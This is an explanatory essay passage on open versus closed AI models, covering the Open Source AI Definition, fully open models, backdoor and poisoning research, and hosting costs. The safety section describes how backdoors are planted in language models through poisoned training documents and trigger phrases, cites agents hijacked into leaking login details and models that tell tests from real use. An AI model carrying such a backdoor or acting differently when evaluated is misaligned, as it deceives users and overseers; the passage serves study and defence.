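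Further training can improve a finished model enough that "superficial" seems too strong a word for the change. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a family of small models. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the largest model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). Ai2 had all of the original training data, but this kind of training starts from the finished weights, so an outsider could do it without the data.

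The opposing view is that the data is the source and the weights are only the output. *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, a proposal on the Open Source Initiative's forum, calls a model the result of applying source code to "source data". The proposal would let developers use proprietary data if they gave others the means to modify the system so that it used only open data.

Both views describe something developers do. To correct the pint mistake, Alibaba would probably fine-tune the existing weights. To make the next generation of Qwen, or to remove everything the model had learned from a particular website, it would go back to the data and train again. So the preferred form depends on the change, and someone who has only the weights can make only some of the changes that the original developer can.

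### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a two-year process. The definition carries over the four freedoms from software. To meet the definition, a developer has to publish the weights, the complete code (including the code that prepared the data), and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

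The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires developers to describe all the training data, including any they can't share, and to say where to get whatever is public or for sale. Its requirement for training code goes further than the rules for software, which allow a developer to use a proprietary compiler. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that compilers follow common standards and training code does not.

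The main reason for not requiring all the data is legal. Patients may let a developer train a medical model on their records but not publish them. European copyright law allows some training on copyrighted text without letting the developer redistribute it, as All Things Open points out in defence of the definition. Copyright also varies between countries. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, over which the Italian state claims rights. Requiring all the data would limit open source AI to data that anyone may republish, while closed competitors could use much more.

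The Initiative's FAQ says that developers must share any data that others may legally copy and redistribute, but the definition requires only a list of public data and where to find it. When the websites hosting that data disappear, the list won't help anyone retrain the model.

The Free Software Foundation is stricter about medical data. In a statement quoted in the OSPO Alliance slides, it says it would call an application trained on such data "nonfree", though using it might be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy was undecided whether respecting users' rights requires public training data, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. Other critics think the definition is too strict to be useful, since none of the leading commercial releases meets it. *OSI AI (2024)* rejects the Initiative's claim to speak for a consensus, because people had argued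 so publicly about the data.

The Initiative says that outsiders should have the same ability to fork a system as its original developers. When the training data is secret, outsiders cannot make some changes. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its own private records, only that hospital can remove one group of patients from the data and train again. The Initiative suggests that another hospital could assemble similar records from its own patients, or that an outsider could retrain the model on only the public part of the data. Either approach might produce a good model, but it would differ from the one the first hospital could make.

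Paris and colleagues also question whether a yes or no can describe systems with many parts, some open and some not. The Initiative defends a single threshold, partly because lawmakers need to know which systems qualify for open source exemptions.

When the definition came out, the Initiative's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, called it "a starting point" for further work (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024). The Initiative presented recommendations for an updated version at a conference a year later, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1*. In October 2026 it held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, but its website still listed version 1.0 the following month (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that whether data counts as source remains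 unresolved outside the Initiative too.

### What fully open models can do

The Initiative's volunteers tested the definition on existing models. The models that passed were Ai2's Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5, and the LLM360 project's Amber and CrystalCoder. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not pass.

Olmo is probably the best-known family of fully open models. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. A member of the team called the larger one the best base model of its size, open or not, in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. (A base model is one that has not yet had the later training that makes it a helpful assistant.) The smaller models trail their open-weight competitors. *Olmo Hybrid (2026)* compares base models on Ai2's own sets of maths and programming tests:

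| Base model | Weights | Training tokens | Computing (10²³ operations) | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.6 | 54.6 | 30.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.6 | 55.1 | 32.4 |
| Falcon H1 | 7 billion | 12 trillion | 5.5 | 65.7 | 45.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion, 3 billion in use at a time | 25 trillion | 5.4 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 17.3 | 67.2 | 46.2 |

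Qwen 3 beats Olmo Hybrid by 12 points in maths and 14 in programming. But Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on six times as much text and used almost seven times as much computing, so the difference may be due more to money than to openness. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which like Olmo Hybrid comes with training data, slightly outscores Qwen 3 in programming, but not in maths.

Newer fully open models seem to have narrowed the gap at small sizes. *Instella-MoE Technical Report (2026)*, from September, describes a model trained on AMD's chips. The model has 16 billion weights and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Its developers report that it matches or beats the open-weight models in their comparison that use a similar number per token. Olmicro's largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, still trails Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 on long texts.

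None of these models is nearly as capable as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, while K3's 2025 predecessor, Kimi K2, already had a trillion. A customer who wants the most capable downloadable model therefore has to accept that its training data is secret.

### What outsiders have built from fully open models

AMD's first Instella model, from 2025, is a fork that weights alone would not have allowed. AMD adapted Ai2's training code to its own chips, changed the design, and trained a new model with 3 billion weights. AMD used only openly available data, including Ai2's published collections, and the model's results were competitive with those of leading open-weight models of similar size, according to a summary in *Puro-2B (2026)*.

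Researchers have used fully open models more than product developers have, mainly to study how models learn. Along with the finished weights, Ai2 and similar projects publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When? (2026)* took about 20 checkpoints from the early training of each of nine models to test when and in what order skills appear. Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, were trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and code, so the researchers could also study the effect of the training data.

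*Represented but misread (2026)* studied how later training changes the way a model uses what it has already learned. For Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, the researchers could only compare each model before and after that training. For Olmo and Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, they could follow the change stage by stage. Any developer could publish checkpoints, which are weights saved during training, without publishing its data, but few open-weight developers release many, whereas Olmicro comes with 1,707.

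Fully open models also let researchers measure how much a model repeats its training data, which Marcus noted they can't do with weights alone. Wiggers (2026) notes in *Introducing Olmicro* that researchers have used Pythia's checkpoints and shared training recipe to study how models memorise text.

Some outsiders now insist that everything they build from be fully open. *Project Greenhouse (2026)* calls for search agents, programs that look things up and write an answer, in which every component is open. It does not count Ai2's DR Tulu as one. Ai2 published DR Tulu's training data and code, but built it from an open-weight model whose original data is secret.

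### Which freedoms survive

The freedoms to use and share carry over best from open source software to AI models. Someone who downloads a model under a permissive licence can run it for any purpose and pass it on, altered or not, just as they could with libpng. Where these freedoms are missing, as with Llama, the licence is usually the cause.

Publishing a model's weights preserves part of the freedom to study it. Researchers can examine the model's internal calculations and run as many experiments as they like, which a closed model's developer would not normally allow. But they often can't find out why the model behaves as it does, because the explanation may lie in training data they have never seen.

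Each user can still change a published model, and fine-tuning can do much more than adjust its tone. But Linux got better for everyone because thousands of people's small changes ended up in the same program, and this mostly doesn't happen with models. Merging might restore some of this if it becomes reliable with contributions from strangers. For now, outsiders' work reaches other users mainly through tools, datasets and published methods, and it improves the next major model only if that model's developer decides to use it. If the developer publishes the data and training code, outsiders who can afford to train their own model no longer depend on that decision, but others still do.

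## Whether publication makes a model safer for those who use it

When a bank runs somebody else's software, a bug can leak customers' data, and a backdoor (a hidden way in, planted on purpose) can let a thief read files or approve loans. Supporters of open source argue that publishing the code protects the bank, because outsiders find such faults and fix them. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter say published weights likewise let "many teams" discover and remedy vulnerabilities. Whether strangers might use the same model to harm third parties is a separate question.

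### How well the argument holds for code

The usual slogan is Eric Raymond's, which Nobel and colleagues word as "many eyes make all bugs shallow". For this to protect the bank, someone outside the developer's team has to notice the fault and work out its cause, and a fix then has to reach the bank's computers. Publishing the code makes this possible but doesn't ensure that it happens.

Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows that a fault in published code can go unnoticed for a long time. Two computers with an encrypted connection can check that it is still working by exchanging a short message. The sender states the message's length, and the receiver sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a four-letter word, claim that it had 500 letters, and get back the word plus the next 496 characters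 in the server's memory. Each request could fetch up to 64 kilobytes, sometimes including passwords or the server's private keys.

One of OpenSSL's four core developers had reviewed the code and missed the error. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and nobody reported the bug until April 2014, when a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently. By then it affected about 17% of the web's secure servers. Anyone could have read the code during those two years, but reading encryption code is dull and difficult, and few people did. The libpng memory error went unfixed for about three decades.

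Openness was more useful once somebody had found the bug. *The Heartbleed Bug*, the discoverers' website, explains that the fault was in OpenSSL's code, not in the protocol, so other implementations were safe. The fix compared the stated length with the real one. OpenSSL published it on the day the bug became public, and any programmer could read the new code and see that it worked.

The backdoor in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems include, was deliberate. In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz's code, which somebody had altered to interfere with the login program (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as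 files for testing xz. But a line that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases from which distributors such as Debian built their own versions, so someone who read only the repository would have missed the attack.

Freund, who says he is "not a security researcher", caught the backdoor when it was mostly in pre-release versions of Linux. He noticed a delay while running the program, and access to the code then made it possible to find the cause. Supporters of open source can fairly call this a success, since a customer with a slow closed program could have done little more than complain to the supplier. But it was also lucky, because nobody had found the backdoor by reading the code, and a more efficient one might have caused no noticeable delay.

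AI tools can now read open code much faster than people can. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because a model can go through code that no volunteer would want to read, the many-readers argument is stronger for software than it was in 2014. But somebody still has to check each report and write a fix, and users have less time to install it because attackers can search the same code with similar tools.

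### Why having the weights does not mean being able to read them

A backdoor in ordinary code is in a particular place, where the program has to compare what the user typed with a secret value, such as "swordfish", and behave differently if they match. The attacker can disguise the comparison, as in the xz backdoor, but a patient reader can find it by following the program's instructions.

A language model can learn the same rule without any such line. It converts "swordfish" into a long list of numbers, then multiplies these by other numbers and adds the results, through dozens of layers. The weights used to recognise the word also help the model write recipes and summarise invoices. Reading all the weights of a 4-billion-weight model at one per second would take about 127 years and still not show whether it had a backdoor, because no single weight stands for the rule.

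Testing can't cover every case either. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to find it by chance. Freund noticed the xz backdoor because its extra work slowed down logins. A typical language model performs about the same number of calculations for every token, so a backdoor in its weights need not slow it down, and that clue would probably be missing.

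### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Better tools might eventually make weights readable, but inspection has mathematical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals to customers.

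Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which outputs 1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". The dishonest company produces another classifier, *g*, and the key. Given any application *x*, the key lets the company make a nearly identical application *x′* for which *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model.

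Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. One applies to any model, but only when the bank can just submit applications and read the decisions. It relies on digital signatures, which are strings of digits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that checks unimportant details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and reverses the decision if they contain a valid signature. To find even one application that the original and altered models treat differently, the bank would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Someone who has the weights might still find the added component by looking for it, so this result is a reason to prefer published models.

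The other result holds even if the bank has the weights and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in the random numbers the method starts from, choosing ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no fast solution. Many cryptographers accept assumptions of this kind, and some modern encryption depends on them.

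Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result only for two simple types of model, those that use a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proof doesn't cover language models, which have many layers, and it isn't evidence that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in Llama or Qwen. But it means a bank can't assume that a model has no backdoor merely because the bank can inspect everything, and publishing the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem.

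The paper suggests remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company had trained the model as agreed, though producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training. The customer could also add random noise to each input to disrupt the small alterations that set off the backdoor. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise makes the model useless.

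### When a defender can reconstruct the trigger

Defenders have better prospects against attackers who can't choose the random numbers or edit the weights, and can only slip bad examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that such an attacker depends on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same training method to learn the rule that identifies triggers. If that rule is too complicated to learn from examples, the attack doesn't work.

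Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a simple secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models classified 85% to 93% correctly. Under a much more complicated rule, with a secret multiplier for every position, both sides' models did no better than chance.

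The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and a bank that has never seen its model misbehave has none. The weights can help the bank find some. In another of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search method run on a poisoned model supplied good enough examples for the simpler rules, but it often failed on the most complex ones. The proof also doesn't cover the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the secret doesn't enter through the training examples.

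### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

Both open and closed models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

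The researchers trained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

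A hundred documents did not reliably poison any of the models, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents supplied about 420,000, or one in every 620,000. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect it.

The study has important limits. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to plant and does little damage. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor.

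Two studies from 2026 examined later training and got different results:

- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and then trained the model on clean examples of preferred answers. The clean training switched the backdoor off.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the original training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived all the clean training and made the agents run a harmful command when the trigger appeared. It was stronger in larger models, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

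The two studies planted different behaviours at different stages, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a user shouldn't count on a developer's later training to remove whatever was in the original text. Hu and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in the largest ones.

A customer of a closed model faces the same danger, since the model's developer also trains on web text. The case for openness depends on whether people who have the weights can do more about that danger.

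### What researchers can do with the weights

Researchers who have the weights can look for a backdoor that they know nothing about. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company describes a scanner that uses three peculiarities of poisoned models:

1. They tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally surround a conversation, and the model often responds with fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
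2. The trigger changes the model's internal calculations. The model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, and its reply becomes much more predictable.
3. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none in such a test. A website with two million mostly clean models would need a far lower rate.

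The 36 successes were also on models trained to give a fixed response. Backdoors with varied responses, such as different pieces of insecure code, were harder to reconstruct. The scanner also relies on approximate versions of a trigger setting off the backdoor, which may not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeated an insult when a prompt began with a word related to deployment. The paper's method found similar phrases, including "you are now deployed", that would have given an investigator a useful clue, but none of them set off the backdoor.

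Other researchers are studying how a backdoor works inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used a second network to break the model's internal activity into separate patterns. Some patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other patterns could stop the switch. This method can partly show how a model works, but the researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it.

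An outsider who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot use any of these methods. The developer could use them, or let selected researchers do so, but customers would have to trust its account of the results. Evidence from inside the model may also become more important, because a model's answers during a test may be a poor guide to its later behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

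Published weights also make tests repeatable. If a researcher repeats a test on a closed model a year later and gets a different result, the model may have changed, whereas a downloaded file stays the same. Souly and colleagues relied on this in one experiment, where they resumed the training of Pythia, a fully open model, from a copy saved halfway through. This let them try many kinds of poisoning without starting from scratch each time.

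Governments have evaluated Chinese open models too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent out users' login details. The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but sceptics can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat the tests on them. They can repeat the tests on the American models only while the companies still offer the same versions.

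### Who repairs a fault, and who installs the repair

Finding a fault does little for the bank until somebody fixes it, and here models differ more from ordinary software.

| | Open source program | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can look for the cause | Anyone who can read the code | Anyone who can experiment on the weights, but the cause may lie in unpublished data | Mainly the developer |
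| Who can issue a fix | The maintainers or any other programmer | The developer or anyone able to retrain the model | The developer |
| Who installs it | Each user | Each user | The developer, for all customers at once |
| How a user can check it | Read the changed lines and run tests | Run tests and examine the model's internal activity | Run tests through the service |
| What a user can do alone | Change the code, switch off a feature or use another program | Retrain the model, limit what it can do or use another one | Limit what the model can do or use another one |

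Heartbleed shows that repair can be slow even when the fix is simple and free. Two and a half months after OpenSSL published the fix, more than 300,000 public servers were still vulnerable, and a 2019 search found about 91,000 vulnerable devices. Installing the new version wasn't always enough, because an attacker might already have stolen a website's private keys. A month after the announcement, only 43% of the affected websites had replaced their security certificates, and some of those had reused the old keys.

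Users of OpenSSL could protect themselves without waiting for anyone by compiling the library without the faulty feature, and they would lose almost nothing. A model has no setting that turns off one learned behaviour. Blocking a backdoor's trigger phrase may not work either, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful responses.

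People with the weights can try to remove the behaviour. The pruning paper proposes a defence that removes parts of the network, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a training method that made it easier to remove backdoors from the tested models without knowing the trigger. Neither method is guaranteed to work, and the user can't confirm the repair by reading the weights. If a retrained model stops misbehaving on a thousand test prompts, the backdoor may be gone, or it may now respond only to prompts that nobody has tried. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair models, so a company's main option when the scanner flags one is to discard it.

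Accidental faults are also hard to repair without the training data. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data includes formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can train the model to use the word less. If a fault is more serious and more deeply ingrained, they may have to ask the developer to fix it, much as they would with a closed model.

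If an open model's developer publishes corrected weights, each business has to install them and redo its own fine-tuning and tests. Many will put this off, as website owners did with Heartbleed, and the altered copies that other people have published won't change. A closed model's developer can replace the faulty version for every customer overnight. For a known fault, a closed model is probably the safest option for a small firm with no security staff, but the firm then depends on the developer to admit the fault, fix it properly and not introduce another in the next update.

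The user's best protection against an unknown backdoor may depend little on whether the model is open. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, screening their commands and asking a person to approve risky ones. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to act before it can do damage. A bank can apply them to an open or a closed model, though an open model also allows it to keep the whole system on its own machines.

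### How much of the many-readers argument carries over

Of the safety arguments for open source software, the one about finding faults applies best to AI models. Publishing a model's weights lets far more people test it and run experiments that customers of a closed service cannot. If a developer misrepresents how a published model behaves, outsiders have a good chance of catching it. They are much less likely to catch a deliberate backdoor with a rare trigger, and probably no scanner will be able to certify every model as free of backdoors.

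The argument that openness helps people fix faults applies less well to models than to software. A programmer who understood Heartbleed could write a repair that worked for everyone and that everyone could check. Someone who finds a fault in a model can warn other users, and perhaps publish a retrained version, but those users have to rely on tests instead of reading the change. Publication therefore helps most when a business has the skill to test a model before installing it and is willing to reject it. A business that downloads the weights and never looks at them again gets little protection from other people's scrutiny, and it also misses the repairs that a closed model's developer would have installed.

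## Who pays for open models and who can afford to run them

A company that uses libpng doesn't have to pay for it, and can keep using it even if the developers lose interest. The arguments that openness shares costs and frees users from a single supplier both rest on cases like this. These arguments work for software like libpng because programmers can write it a piece at a time and anyone can copy it for almost nothing. A large AI model, however, needs a huge investment before anyone can use it, and each use adds to the cost.

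### What it would cost to replace open source software

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of open source software in a 2024 Harvard working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*. They calculated what it would cost to hire programmers to write the software again, because free code has no sales to add up. They used data on the open source packages inside companies' products and websites, estimated the labour each package would take from the amount of code in it, and multiplied by programmers' wages.

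*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) estimates that rewriting all the widely used open source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, with estimates from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The ratio of these costs suggests that a typical piece of this code saves about 2,100 companies from writing it. The Stack quotes a third result, that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

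The estimate in the trillions of dollars is easy to misread. If libpng vanished, somebody would write a replacement and sell it to the thousands of other companies that need it, instead of each company writing its own. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, sponsored the research. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, called the paper "fundamentally flawed", though helpful in parts. The $4.15 billion estimate better shows how little sharing can cost. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports that the foundation has roughly 1,500 member companies. If they split the whole cost equally, each would make a single payment of about $2.8 million.

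Open source work is more concentrated than people commonly think. About 3,000 programmers, 5% of the total, produced over 93% of the value by the first measure, but any of them could start with one useful function and no budget.

### Training has to be paid for in advance

Somebody has to commit the money for a model's whole training run before there is anything useful to share. A program may already be useful with a tenth of its planned features, but a model that has had a tenth of its training is a bad model, and ten organisations that each do a tenth of the training can't simply combine the results. Most sponsors of large open models are single companies, though several institutions can pool their money before training starts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the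 weights, data and code.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, collects the best-known cost figures. The first three in this table are outside estimates from Stanford's AI Index, and the last is DeepSeek's own figure.

| Model | Access | Computing cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Closed | $79 million |
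| Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Closed | $192 million |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | $170 million |
| DeepSeek's base model for R1 | Open-weight | $5.6 million |

DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research or experiments comparing designs. The reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1 cost about $294,000 more. Taboga notes that analysts later doubted DeepSeek's cost claims.

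Developing a model costs more than its final training run, because a laboratory also pays for staff, data, chips and designs that fail. Much of the confusion about cheap models comes from treating the cost of that run as the total. It is roughly what a rival would spend to repeat the run if it already had the recipe, but a laboratory that has to discover its own recipe will spend far more.

Developers rarely publish even the smaller figure for their 2026 models. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* says that Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 explains the methods in detail but not how many chips the company used, for how long or on how much text. K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, against 37 billion for DeepSeek's model, so each token of training text takes about 2.8 times as much computing. As a very rough estimate, at DeepSeek's cost per calculation, K3's final run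 would have cost about $16 million on the same amount of text and $63 million on four times as much. The true figure could easily lie outside that range.

In 2025, an analyst asked Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, about open models. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he answered, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, but Amazon released an open model a year later.

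### The memory a large model needs

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model requires enough fast memory to hold them all. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. Accelerators, the specialized chips that run such models, often have 80 GB of memory each, so the model needs at least 13 of them. That leaves only 40 GB for working memory, which has to include a record of every conversation in progress, so in practice a company would need more accelerators.

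Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. The published files for K3 come to 1.56 TB, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), or a little over half a byte per weight.

| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Smallest hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, compressed | 27 billion | 0.5 | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
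| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 accelerators |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.78 trillion | 0.56 | 1,560 GB | 20 accelerators |
| Kimi K3, uncompressed | 2.78 trillion | 2 | 5,560 GB | 70 accelerators |

K3 uses less than 4% of its weights for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic. It doesn't reduce the memory needed by much, because the next token may use different weights.

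Suppose a company rents 20 accelerators at $2 an hour each to run K3. It pays $960 a day whether anyone uses the model or not. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens when it launched K3, so the company would have to generate 64 million tokens a day to match that price, ignoring charges for input. At the speed Taboga gives for Moonshot's service, 32.9 tokens a second, that would take about 23 users generating output around the clock. A large software company might use that many tokens, but a law firm with 50 employees would not.

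A small open model can run on a laptop. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was running Qwen 3.8 27B on one in November 2026, according to a page of Willison's blog that also lists newer posts (Willison, 2025). Someone who does this needs no supplier and pays only for electricity, but the model's quality is lower. Mozilla reports that on one widely used index in September, the best open model that fits on a single accelerator scored 23 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one server scored ten points below.

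### Hosting firms and their prices

Most people who use a large open model buy access from a company that hosts it. A host can run the model more cheaply than a single user could because it serves many customers at once. To produce a token, an accelerator fetches the relevant weights from memory, and the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If 50 customers are waiting, the accelerator can fetch a set of weights once and use it for several of them. Serving many customers also keeps the machines busy at hours when any one customer's would be idle.

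This is still a kind of dependence, but milder than with a closed model. If the licence allows, anyone with enough accelerators can offer an open model without having paid to train it. Taboga points out that this ties the price of DeepSeek R1 to the cost of renting accelerators, whereas a single company sets the price of a closed model.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined 29 hosts visible in late 2025 to AI Ping, a service that directs requests between them. Of these, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Choosing among hosts cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with using the official service. List prices varied less than this saving might suggest, because many hosts charged close to the developer's own price. Hosts differed more in speed, reliability and how much text they accepted at once, so a customer has to test the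 host as well as the model. Li and colleagues work for AI Ping, which benefits if switching hosts is worthwhile, and they did not establish that the cheaper answers were equally good.

In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. According to Mozilla, this was the first such increase for an open model. It tested the argument that open models make customers less dependent on their developers. DeepSeek's customers could take the same model to another host, which customers of a closed model can do only if its developer has licensed another host.

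Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and soon paused new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. No other company could host the model until Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. After that, other hosts were limited by the supply of accelerators and by the licence, which RedMonk calls more restrictive than the one for Moonshot's previous model. Alibaba also put commercial restrictions on the largest version of Qwen 3.8. Because so few customers can run these models themselves, a licence that keeps other hosts out takes away most of the independence that publishing the weights seems to offer.

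Hosting has nevertheless become a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the host Fireworks was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface at the end of March. Some companies still pay more to host models themselves so that their data never leaves their own machines, as Gupta describes in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*.

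### What customers save and why many don't switch

Nagle, who worked on the study of open source software, later examined the market for models with Daniel Yue, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there, at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance. Nagle and Yue estimated that using open models more could save about $25 billion a year worldwide, according to Taboga.

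That figure depends on how many tasks don't need the last 10% of performance. If a slightly worse model makes a programmer spend an extra hour finding a bug, the company loses far more than it saved on tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best accuracy for the money at low and middle prices, but closed models achieved the highest accuracy.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The comparison is between different models, and cheaper ones are often worse, so it probably understates how much use would rise if a single model's price fell. Demirer and colleagues, cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), found that open models' share of one marketplace changed with their relative price and capability.

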